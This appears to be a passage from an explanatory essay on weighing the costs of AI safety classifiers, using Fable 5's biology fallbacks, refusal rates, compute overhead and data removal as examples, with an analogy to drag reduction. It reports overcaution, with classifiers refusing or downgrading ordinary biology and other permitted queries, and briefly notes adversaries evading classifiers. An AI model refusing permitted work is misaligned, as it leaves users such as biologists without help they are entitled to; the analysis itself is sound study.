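Claude Fable 5 began close to this extreme in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other work while the classifier improved. Biology requests that the classifier flags go to a less capable model. An update in August reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so professional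 biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5 for research.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks is measured against a deliberately strict first classifier. If that classifier had triggered fallbacks on 90 of every 100 harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave about 14. If it had triggered them on only 20, the same cut would leave 3. The reduction also needs to be read alongside the miss rate, because a classifier can reduce fallbacks by missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful content, but that statement doesn't include a miss rate.

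In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that annoyed users judged Fable 5 against the wrong baseline. Its safeguards fired on something like 5% of ordinary queries, and users compared it with Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards. For Mowshowitz, the realistic alternative was using the older Claude Opus 4.8 for every query. According to Anthropic's technical report, *Claude Fable 5*, the model scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't fire and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do.

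Suppose an answer from Mythos 5 is worth 80 and one from Opus 4.8 is worth 70. If 5% of requests fall back to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 averages 79.5, which is 0.5 less than Mythos 5 and 9.5 more than Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz's baseline is the right one for a customer choosing between available models, but an engineer who wants to reduce the loss in value caused by the classifiers has to compare the same model with and without them. The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed among users. A biologist whose requests all fell back would receive answers worth 70 and gain nothing from the new model.

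Moonshot removed material before the model learned from it, so its method has no classifier to run. The removal could still weaken the model at ordinary coding or defensive security work. Measuring that would require testing both versions on those tasks, as Moonshot did for hacking. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. This shows that it is still good at coding, but not how much the removal reduced its performance, because that requires the other version's score.

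The extra computing power a safeguard uses is its easiest drawback to measure. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an early version of the classifiers increased computing power use by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The extra computing power is like the power used for actuation in drag reduction, because the classifier and the model use the same resource and their consumption can be added.

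### Harms and refusals have no common unit

Blocked attacks, refused homework questions and computing time cannot simply be subtracted from one another, as the terms in the net energy saving S can. In the table above, switching from the selective classifier to refusing everything blocks one more harmful request and loses 9,890 useful answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many useful answers someone would give up to stop one misuse. Few people would give up 9,890 to block an insulting poem, but many might to prevent a serious biological attack. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with strict safeguards, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

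A price could put the harm a safeguard prevents and the burden it imposes in the same units, as it did for energy and travel time in a pipeline. But a pipeline's operator pays for both the pump and the device, whereas a safeguard burdens the developer and its users, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. If the developer set the price, it would probably give those people too little weight.

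The benefit of a safeguard is also harder to measure than a saving in power. Blocking a request does not necessarily prevent harm, since the user may turn to another model. The government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking, so a refusal from another model might only have delayed an attacker. Unlike a drag-reduction device, a classifier also faces people who look for ways around it, so its success rate can be lower after release than in tests.

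Some comparisons need no conversion. If one classifier blocks more harmful requests than another, refuses fewer harmless ones and uses no more computing power, it is better however heavily misuse is weighted. Developers can reveal such cases by testing each classifier at several levels of strictness and reporting the three quantities separately. Where one classifier blocks more and the other refuses less, developers can use the same figures to calculate how many useful answers would be lost for each additional harmful request blocked.
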